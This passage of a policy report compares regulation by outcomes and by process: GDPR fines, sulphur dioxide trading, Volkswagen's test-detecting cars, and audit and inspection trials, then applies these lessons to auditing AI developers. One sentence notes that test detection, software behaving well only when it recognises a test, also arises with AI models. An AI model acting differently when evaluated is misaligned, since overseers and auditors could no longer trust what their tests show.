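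Phone apps changed less. In *Before and after GDPR* (2021), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found only limited change in how many contained third-party tracking software. But the presence of this software does not show how much data it sends.

The largest measured effect is on how much data companies keep. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data than they would have if they had followed the American trend. This suggests that the law changed more than paperwork. However, the records do not show what the firms deleted or stopped collecting, so the reduction may include harmless business data as well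 as sensitive personal information.

### Who pays the fines

By January 2026, European regulators had announced GDPR fines of €7.1bn, including about €1.2bn in the previous year, according to the *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper. The total includes Amazon's €746m fine, which a court has since annulled, and some French fines under other privacy rules. Without Amazon's fine, it would be about €6.4bn. The table shows the three largest fines in the survey and the later one against Google.

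| Company | Year | Fine | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2023 | €1.2bn | Sent data to the US without adequate protection |
| Amazon | 2021 | €746m (annulled) | Targeted advertising without a valid legal basis |
| TikTok | 2025 | €530m | Sent data to China without ensuring and demonstrating equivalent protection |
| Google | 2026 | €403m | Unlawful use and retention of location data, and lack of transparency |

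All four fines were mainly for how the companies used data. Meta had the expected documents, standard contracts with clauses that the EU had approved for sending data abroad, but the Irish regulator fined it because a contract between companies cannot stop American authorities from accessing the data. The €16,000 fine for Kymen Vesi's missing assessment was much smaller, but so was the company. In the TikTok and Google decisions, the regulator objected both to what the companies did and to what they could not demonstrate.

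The threat of fines is weaker than the total imposed suggests. The Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5bn in fines but has collected barely €20m, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay, and appeals can take years. Google's case, which concerned its conduct between May 2018 and February 2020, had already taken over six and a half years.

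Most cases end without a fine. In 2025 noyb, which files many complaints itself and wants stricter enforcement, calculated from regulators' statistics that 1.3 per cent of the regulators' cases between 2018 and 2023 had led to one. Some cases end without a fine because the complaint is unfounded or because the regulator gets the company to correct the problem.

Amazon's case shows that a regulator's order can change a company's practices even when the fine is annulled. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled the fine because the regulator, the CNPD, had not considered whether Amazon was at fault. The EU Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023, after the CNPD's original decision, that regulators may fine only intentional or negligent breaches. The CNPD now has to reconsider the fine. The CNPD (2026) emphasises that the court upheld its main findings and that Amazon had already changed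 its advertising practices to comply with the order.

### Decisions against AI developers

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15m in late 2024 over ChatGPT. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the regulator alleged that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis, had not given people enough information, had no system for checking users' ages and had failed to report a data breach. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the case belonged to the Irish regulator because OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary during the investigation. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so the Irish regulator can still take up the allegations.

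No other European regulator had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by then, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). But regulators obtained several changes without a fine. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts for almost a year and returned with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. X agreed to stop using certain European posts to train its chatbot Grok after the Irish regulator took it to court.

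In these cases the regulator threatened to stop an activity the company wanted to continue. A ban applies at once and its effect does not depend on how much the company can pay, whereas a €15m fine years later would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. Bans have less force against a company with no European business to lose. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition database from billions of online photos, was fined €20m each by Italy, France and Greece. A British tribunal overturned another fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025.

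### Fewer records for smaller companies

The EU is now reducing some of the paperwork. Article 30 already exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping records, unless they use personal data regularly, as any organisation with a payroll does. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader exemption for organisations with fewer than 750 staff, and the European Parliament sought to raise this to 1,000. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported in late November that the Parliament had adopted the exemption for companies with fewer than 1,000 staff, except where their use of data creates a high risk.

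The change may save less work than it appears to. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it a "halfway attempt at simplification". Companies must still work out which of their activities are high-risk and assess those, and many will want a record anyway to keep track of their data. A record kept for that reason is useful to the company as well as to the regulator.

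The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from November 2025, would change how companies report data breaches. DLA Piper reports that the Commission wants companies to notify regulators only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and to have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Regulators received an average of 443 notifications a day in the year to January 2026, 22 per cent more than the year before, so the change could leave them more time for serious incidents. It would also give companies more discretion to decide that their own breaches are not serious. The Commission also proposed a common EU template for impact assessments, which would make them easier to compare but also easier to fill in without much thought. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, while the Parliament had yet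 to settle its own.

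## Emissions limits: sulphur dioxide from power plants and the diesel test cheat

Outcome-based rules should suit air pollution better than data protection, because an instrument can measure how much gas leaves a chimney or an exhaust pipe. In the United States, such a rule has worked for power plants, which have almost always complied with their limits on sulphur dioxide since 1995. But the limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars failed badly. For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold cars that met it in the laboratory and emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

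### Tons instead of local air

Acid rain was partly caused by an earlier outcome-based rule. In the 1970s the federal government set standards for the concentration of sulphur dioxide in local air. Electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many of them over 500 feet high, which made nearby air cleaner but let the gas travel tens or hundreds of miles before it came down as acid rain. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, describe acid rain as largely a consequence of complying with the local standards.

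In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which limits the total tons of sulphur dioxide emitted, so a taller chimney no longer helps a plant comply. The limits applied from 1995 to the 263 most polluting generating units and from 2000 to about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the mainland United States. The program allowed these units to emit a combined 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

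The government divided this total into allowances, each worth one ton, and gave them to the plants. A plant that emits more than its allowances cover must buy more, and a plant that emits less can sell or save its spare ones. Suppose plant A can remove a ton of sulphur dioxide for $100, plant B can do it for $500, and an allowance costs $300. If plant A removes an extra ton and sells the allowance to plant B, each is $200 better off and total emissions stay the same. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that trading cost between 15 and 90 per cent less than various rules prescribing how each plant must cut its emissions.

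### Monitors in the chimney

Emissions trading works only if everyone trusts the count of tons emitted. Coal-fired units have instruments in the chimney that continuously measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow rate of the exhaust gas. The company sends the hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter. For some units that burn oil or gas, the company may instead calculate emissions from the fuel used.

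The company runs its own monitor, so it could benefit if the monitor broke down whenever emissions were high. The program removes this incentive by requiring the company to replace missing readings with estimates that are probably too high. The more often the monitor fails, the higher the estimates become, and the more allowances the company needs. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte describe other such incentives in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006). A company with a very accurate monitor has to test it only once a year instead of twice. If a test shows that the monitor reads too low, the company must correct its figures upwards. EPA also checks the data with software it does not share with companies, for example to find plants whose electricity output does not match their reported fuel use.

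At the end of the year, EPA compares each plant's emissions with its allowances. The owner of a plant with too few allowances owes a penalty of $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990, and must also make up the excess the following year. EPA generally does not have to go to court to collect the penalty. In 2004 the owners of four of the 3,391 units paid about $1.4m for 465 excess tons. Allowances for those tons would have cost $139,500. Because the penalty was about ten times the price of an allowance, breaking the rule would have saved money only for a company that expected to escape detection about nine times in ten, which continuous monitoring makes very unlikely.

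Schakenbach and colleagues report over 99 per cent compliance and only nine enforcement cases about monitoring in ten years. They worked for EPA, so they had an interest in presenting the program as a success. But Giles, who led EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017 and harshly criticizes many of the agency's other rules, gives the same compliance figure in *Next Generation Compliance* (2022). Giles estimates that, for most environmental rules, at least a quarter of regulated facilities commit serious violations.

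### The effect of cheaper coal

Between 1990 and 2004, power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36 per cent, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, even though coal-fired plants produced 25 per cent more electricity. The program did not cause all of the reduction. Coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana is low in sulphur and cheap to mine, but it used to be expensive to ship to the Midwest. After Congress deregulated rail freight in 1976 and 1980, the shipping cost fell by more than half. Ellerman and Montero (1998), in *The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions*, found that emissions were already falling between 1985 and 1993, mainly for this reason.

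Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that rail deregulation caused about a third of the reductions in the program's early years and the program caused about two thirds. The two causes reinforced each other. About half of the first 263 units complied mainly by burning or mixing in low-sulphur coal, and these units made 59 per cent of the reductions. If Congress had ordered every plant to install a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the exhaust gas, companies might have had little reason to switch to cleaner coal.

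The program's more recent record is harder to interpret. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) gives emissions of 852,000 tons for 2022, 93 per cent below 1995, and 100 per cent compliance. But those emissions were less than a tenth of the program's cap, so complying was easy. When researchers discovered that the pollution was more dangerous to health than they had thought, EPA could not tighten the cap because Congress had not given it the power to. EPA tried to cut emissions further under other parts of the law, and after a court ruling in 2008 it replaced most trading between states with limits for each state. Demand for the original allowances collapsed. They had cost more than $1,200 each in 2005, but in the 2023 auction EPA sold allowances for use from 2030 at two cents each.

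The cap therefore no longer prevents emissions from rising. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, reports that coal plants emitted about 705,000 tons in 2025, 18 per cent more than in 2024, as demand for electricity grew. The rules for missing data also now give plants much less reason to keep their monitors working. Reported emissions at the Limestone plant in Texas rose from about 4,500 to 17,000 tons in 2025, which the owner blamed on a broken monitor and the high estimates it had to use instead. At two cents per allowance, covering the extra 12,500 tons would cost $250. A fixed cap, like the EU's target for reviewing hate speech notices, becomes less useful as performance improves.

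### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

In the official test, a diesel car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. The manufacturer knows the sequence in advance. The car's computer can also detect signs of a test, such as wheels turning quickly while the steering wheel stays still.

Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during the emissions test. Cary Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) says the onboard computers apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory equipment, and the engine then kept its emissions low. On the road it switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy but caused far more pollution. *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment*, an opinion article from the American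 think tank AEI, explains how this saved fuel. Volkswagen used a trap that collects nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. When the trap is full, the engine injects diesel fuel into it to turn the oxides into harmless nitrogen. That fuel doesn't move the car, so using the trap less improves fuel economy.

A small non-profit organisation exposed the deception by paying a university researcher to measure the emissions of two Volkswagens on the road. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that Volkswagen then faced a $14.7bn judgment in the United States, its share price plunged and its chief executive resigned. A penalty this large should have deterred the company if it had expected to be caught, but the official test could not reveal the violation, however often the regulator repeated the test.

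### Truck engines and disputed cases

EPA had dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s. Its laboratory test for heavy truck engines averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force. Manufacturers built engines that passed, but after a truck had been on the open road for some time, the engine's computer changed the fuel settings to improve performance and fuel economy. This raised emissions of nitrogen oxides. Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons and cite an estimate that this was like adding 65 million cars to the roads. The pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

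EPA sued the engine makers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83m, the agency's largest enforcement settlement at the time. The Acid Rain Program also covers nitrogen oxides from some power plants, with the same automatic penalty of $2,000 per excess ton. At that rate, the engine makers would have owed $2bn for a million tons.

The law prohibits "defeat devices", which weaken a vehicle's emission controls outside the test. The truck engine makers denied that they had used any, and the settlement did not resolve whether they had. The makers' defenders pointed out that the engines met EPA's standard on EPA's own test. Critics also accused the agency of using a lawsuit to impose limits it had failed to introduce by regulation. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* argues in reply that the case was ordinary law enforcement.

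A diesel car can have high emissions on the road even if its manufacturer has not cheated. AEI argues that other makers of diesel cars used a different technology, which treats the exhaust with a urea solution, and kept it working on the road. A car may still exceed the limit when it climbs a steep hill, for example, if the laboratory test includes nothing similar. Such a car can be legal, but each ton of its emissions does as much damage as a ton from a Volkswagen.

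A narrow test can cause harm even when nobody tries to evade it. Coglianese gives the example of early airbags in the United States, which manufacturers had to test with dummies the size of an average man. The airbags saved many lives, but they opened with so much force that they killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

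### Why the results differed

| | Power plants | Volkswagen's diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| When emissions count | All year | During a laboratory test |
| Who or what takes the readings | A monitor in the chimney | Laboratory equipment |
| Could the operator or product recognise a test? | No separate test of emissions to recognise | Yes |
| Penalty | Automatic, for each excess ton | Imposed after an investigation and lawsuit |
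| Time before the regulator finds an excess | Up to about a year | Nearly seven years |

The comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered, because they all occurred together. California's RECLAIM program provides some evidence. It was a similar trading system, with continuous monitors and strict rules for missing data, but without automatic penalties. Giles reports that the state had to inspect and audit every facility each year and take enforcement action against violators one by one. Disputes continued well into the next year, which left companies unsure how many allowances they would need. This suggests that automatic penalties save a regulator a great deal of work. But RECLAIM also had faulty equipment, and its facilities were too varied for the state to use one standard method of calculating emissions.

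Continuous measurement makes cheating harder, but a company can still interfere with the instrument. In 2017 a court sentenced the owner and managers of a power plant in Massachusetts for tampering with monitoring equipment and filing false reports. EPA also compares fuel and electricity figures, so a company that wants to avoid suspicion has to falsify several records consistently. Occasional measurement makes evasion much easier. Giles cites statistical evidence that local governments skip air pollution readings on days when they expect the air to be bad. Estimates can be even less reliable. EPA measured emissions from industrial flares at two refineries and found them more than 20 times higher than the estimates.

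Besides measuring accurately, regulators have to measure the right thing. To reduce ozone, the EPA limited the total amount of certain compounds in petrol and let refiners decide which ones to remove. Refiners complied by removing those that were cheapest to remove, which contributed little to ozone, and researchers found no noticeable improvement in the air. California specified which compounds refiners had to remove. This cost more, but the air became cleaner.

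Tons of sulphur dioxide emitted are a better, though still imperfect, measure of harm than the amount of those compounds in petrol. Congress wanted to protect forests and lakes, which recovered more slowly than expected. Over 95 per cent of the estimated benefits came instead from people breathing fewer of the fine particles that form from the gas. Schmalensee and Stavins report benefits of $59bn to $116bn a year, compared with costs of $0.5bn to $2bn. The damage from a ton depends partly on how many people live downwind, but every allowance covers one ton wherever the plant is. Schmalensee and Stavins find that trading did not create significant local concentrations of pollution, while Giles argues that it moved health risks from some places to others.

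The laboratory test for cars was a much weaker measure because it covered only a small part of a car's use and software could detect when the test had begun, a problem that also arises with AI models. Manheim and Garrabrant include this kind of deliberate exploitation among the forms of Goodhart's law.

### Whether the test or the principle failed

Coglianese and Nash regard the diesel cases as evidence of a general weakness in outcome-based rules. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), they argue that the freedom to choose a method, the main advantage of such rules, also encourages companies to find ways of passing the test that defeat its purpose. They want regulators to keep these rules but to expect evasion and look for it continually. They argue that EPA could have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal because it had already seen the same trick with truck engines.

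Giles thinks any type of rule can succeed or fail, and that the choice of type matters less than how well legislators and regulators design the rule. Giles points out that the coal plants that complied well with the Acid Rain Program often violated another air pollution rule, New Source Review, which requires modern emission controls when a company builds or substantially alters a plant. On this view, the diesel test failed because it measured the wrong conditions, and a better test could have made the same emissions limit work.

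The Volkswagen case mostly supports this view. The cars already had equipment for controlling nitrogen oxides, so a rule that merely required such equipment would not have prevented the fraud. A process-based rule requiring Volkswagen to document how it controlled emissions would have relied on the company to describe its software honestly. Measuring two cars on the road exposed the problem. A regulator could have taken the same measurements at little cost compared with the damage, choosing cars and routes without telling the manufacturer.

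But a better test is not always available or affordable. Giles mentions a review of the five known empirical studies of performance-based rules, and all five found that the rule had missed its goal. Five studies are too few to condemn the approach, and researchers may be more interested in failures. Flexible rules can also be expensive to enforce, because inspectors must understand many ways of complying, and agencies rarely get extra money for this. Sometimes no adequate measure exists. American developers may destroy a wetland if they pay for a replacement elsewhere, but Giles argues that nobody can reliably measure whether the new wetland does everything the old one did, such as filtering water or sheltering wildlife.

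## Field studies of auditors, inspections and required safety plans

Regulators need accurate readings to enforce a pollution limit, but in many countries those readings come from an auditor whom the factory hires. Researchers have tested this arrangement and several process-based rules by comparing factories subject to them with similar factories that were not. In the strongest studies, a lottery decided which factories were affected, so the results cannot be explained by better-run factories choosing stricter checks.

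### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the regulator could cut off the water and electricity of a factory that submitted no audit, and could bar an auditor who filed a false one.

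Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit. The visits and laboratory tests should have cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, so some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on. Industry sued to have the audits abolished because the regulator never followed up on them, but lost.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants and randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of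 weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose figures came closest to these re-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, the old system's auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit and only 7 per cent above it. The re-checks found 19 per cent of these plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but high enough to look believable. Under the new system, the share of reports just below the limit fell to 39 per cent, still well above the 14 per cent found by re-checks. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

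In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to it by lottery than at the plants that had hired it, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and the average reading in the re-checks was 191. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

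The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. When its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants whose readings were high enough to make such action likely.

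The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. About 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

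Duflo and colleagues also tested all the changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But they argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. If the fee did not cover the laboratory tests, an auditor would have little choice but to skip them.

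The same four researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The regulator's own staff made extra inspections of randomly chosen plants. Compliance improved only slightly, apparently because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose.

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025), by Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a more recent trial of an outcome-based rule in Surat. All the plants had continuous monitors in their chimneys, and a lottery placed some of them in a market for particle emissions, similar to the American one for sulphur dioxide. Those plants emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than plants that stayed under the old limits. Since both groups had monitors, the difference came from how the regulator used the readings.

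### Plans that nobody has to follow

Fourteen American states require factories to plan how they will use or release less toxic material. The duty can be weak, as in Massachusetts, where the law leaves companies free to ignore their own plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. Plants that had to plan cut toxic releases by more than other plants, and were more likely to change their production so that it created less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report an earlier version of the result, in which the additional reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals per plant.

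Bennear's result fits the theory behind the Massachusetts law, that companies will find savings if they have to look for them. Without such a law, a manager may suspect that a cheaper solvent exists but not think the search is worth a month of an engineer's time. But a plant can discover each low-cost saving only once. Coglianese and Nash report that many of the researchers and officials at a conference they organised doubted that planning alone would lead companies to invest heavily.

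But states did not adopt these laws at random. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the Massachusetts law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn. Campaigners wanted to ban or phase out many toxic chemicals, and industry agreed to compulsory planning to avoid that. Companies in such a state might have cut their releases even without a planning law, because their neighbours were angry and a ban remained possible.

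The data are also the plants' own estimates, reported to a public federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later study of the state programmes, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figure, depending on whether regulators can verify it. In Gujarat, reported figures were far from measured ones. Bennear's finding is therefore encouraging evidence that compulsory planning can reduce pollution, but weaker evidence than a trial with independent measurements would provide.

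### The chemical industry's own programme

The American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 in response to public distrust after the Bhopal disaster. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside checks on whether they did.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members' toxic releases with those of other chemical companies and found that members were improving more slowly. The whole industry was becoming cleaner in this period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A member could therefore have truthfully reported falling emissions even if the programme had contributed nothing.

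One explanation is free riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that one company's failure to regulate itself often harms the whole industry. By the same logic, a member that does little still benefits from the reputation that other members' efforts build.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a similar result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that members had fewer accidents. The codes may have had more effect where they served the company's interest, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

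From April 2003 the association required members to have their management systems certified by an outside body. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by King, says King's research with Lenox contributed directly to reforming the programme. King and Lenox's comparison predates certification, so it cannot show whether members then began to improve faster than non-members.

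Studies of other certificates suggest that certification alone guarantees little. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified companies in China chose how closely to follow the standard according to how much their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. In their 2006 chapter, Coglianese and Nash cite a British study in which sites with a formal environmental management system kept better records and trained more staff, but had no fewer accidents. They also cite several studies that link such systems to lower emissions, though companies that already care about pollution may be more likely to adopt them.

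### When promises to self-police hold

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Some companies also commit to policing themselves regularly. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which of these companies kept that commitment, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act.

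Companies were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because frequent inspection makes a broken promise easier to discover, while a company that promises only to escape a penalty has what it wanted as soon as it makes the promise. Companies with a poor compliance record were also much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

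*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that sites that committed to self-policing had fewer accidental toxic releases on average and that regulators inspected them less, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). The study found no evidence of fewer releases at sites with a bad record. A regulator that inspects companies less because they have promised to police themselves can therefore remove the pressure that makes them keep the promise, and the companies that most need inspecting have the most to gain from making it.

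Both studies were observational. Companies chose whether to make the commitment, and regulators chose whom to inspect, so unmeasured differences between companies may explain part of the pattern.

### Random inspections and injuries

The effect of an inspection is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit after an accident. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others, and their injury rates often fall afterwards because the accident was unusual. California avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random.

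*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent after an inspection, and the cost of compensating injured workers by 26 per cent. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the effect lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies closed more often, employed fewer people or sold less.

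The researchers used insurance claims rather than the injury logs employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often order a company to keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise while the workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s, after the federal agency OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records, very large factories began reporting more than twice as many injuries.

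A larger federal study had a less certain result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a lottery among 13,251 of the most hazardous American workplaces. Those chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The 3 per cent figure also understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of the others. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, that each actual inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. The 3 per cent figure is stronger evidence on whether inspections work, because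 the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

All of these trials measure what happens after an inspector arrives. Workplaces not chosen in the lottery could also have expected a visit, so the results do not include the effect of any care they took for that reason.

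In testimony, Levine warned about safety programmes that companies join voluntarily. OSHA reports that participants in one such programme have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a company must have a below-average rate to join. Suppose 100 average companies adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. After two years, some will have below-average injury rates by luck, and only these can join. They will then appear to have improved by following the methods.

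### What the cases have in common

The table compares the cases by who does the checking, whether anyone repeats the check, how likely an inspection is and whether the public sees the results.

| Case | Who checks | Findings re-checked? | Inspections | Results public? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Auditor whom the plant chose and paid | Rarely | About four in five plants a year | No | Widespread false reports |
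| Gujarat, new system | Auditor assigned by lottery and paid from a central fund | Yes, a fifth of readings | Similar | No | More honest reports, less pollution |
| State planning laws | The plant; in Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner certifies the plan | Not routinely | Not compared | Yes, reported releases | Larger cuts in reported releases |
| Responsible Care before 2003 | No outside checker required | No | Not compared | Yes, reported releases | Slower cuts than at other companies |
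| Self-policing promises | The company | Depends on the regulator | Varied | Not compared | Companies kept promises more often under close inspection |
| Random safety inspections | Government inspector | Not compared | Certain or likely for chosen workplaces | Not compared | Somewhat fewer injuries |

The cases differ in too many other ways for the table to show what each feature contributes, but the state laws and Responsible Care are still useful to compare. Both required companies to manage their chemicals better, and in both cases the public could look up a plant's reported releases. Only the state laws were associated with faster improvement, so publishing the releases was evidently not enough to make Responsible Care's voluntary codes work.

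Publicizing a confirmed violation can have a strong effect on other workplaces. Starting in 2009, OSHA issued press releases about workplaces fined more than a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared cases with fines just above and just below that amount. After a press release, other workplaces nearby complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The press releases probably worked partly because they reminded other employers that inspectors might visit them too.

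The evidence for independent auditors is stronger, but it supports a more demanding reform than most laws require. Large platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the Digital Services Act, and employers do the same under New York City's law on hiring software. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors already needed professional qualifications, faced limits on repeat appointments and could lose their licences. Auditors still filed false reports because nobody routinely checked their readings and the companies hiring them wanted good results.

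### From factories to software companies

An AI developer that hires its own auditor has the same reason to prefer a lenient one as a Gujarati textile mill does. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market where firms hire their own auditors, though they caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

Re-checking is harder without a standard way to measure. Two engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Paying evaluators to agree with a re-check might then encourage them to use conventional tests instead of good ones. A second evaluator can at least repeat a test on an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. This would expose an invented result, but it wouldn't show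 whether the test was well chosen.

There are few developers of the most advanced AI and few people qualified to examine them. Researchers would learn very little from a randomized experiment with so few companies. Assigning auditors at random could still reduce favouritism, but an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases.

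Planning duties may suit AI developers better than they suit many factories. Coglianese and Nash observe that large companies can often run sophisticated management systems that small ones cannot afford. But the Massachusetts law relied on companies finding savings, and a developer that looks for dangerous abilities in its model is more likely to find a reason to delay a profitable release than a way to save money.

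The harms also differ in frequency. Workers get hurt every year, so researchers who study enough workplaces can detect a 9 per cent reduction in injuries. AI disasters may be too rare for that, so regulators would have to judge inspections by intermediate results, such as how many serious weaknesses inspectors found and whether the developer fixed them.

Gujarat's regulator also used its powers, and in the year before the trial it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. More honest audits reduced pollution because plants had reason to fear that the regulator would act on them. Pornhub, by contrast, received two negative audits on protecting children, and neither led to a penalty.

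## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers must measure whether their hiring software favours some groups of applicants over others, but the law sets no limit on the result. Gujarat's factories, by contrast, had to meet pollution limits, so an accurate reading could get a dirty plant into trouble.

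### The impact ratio

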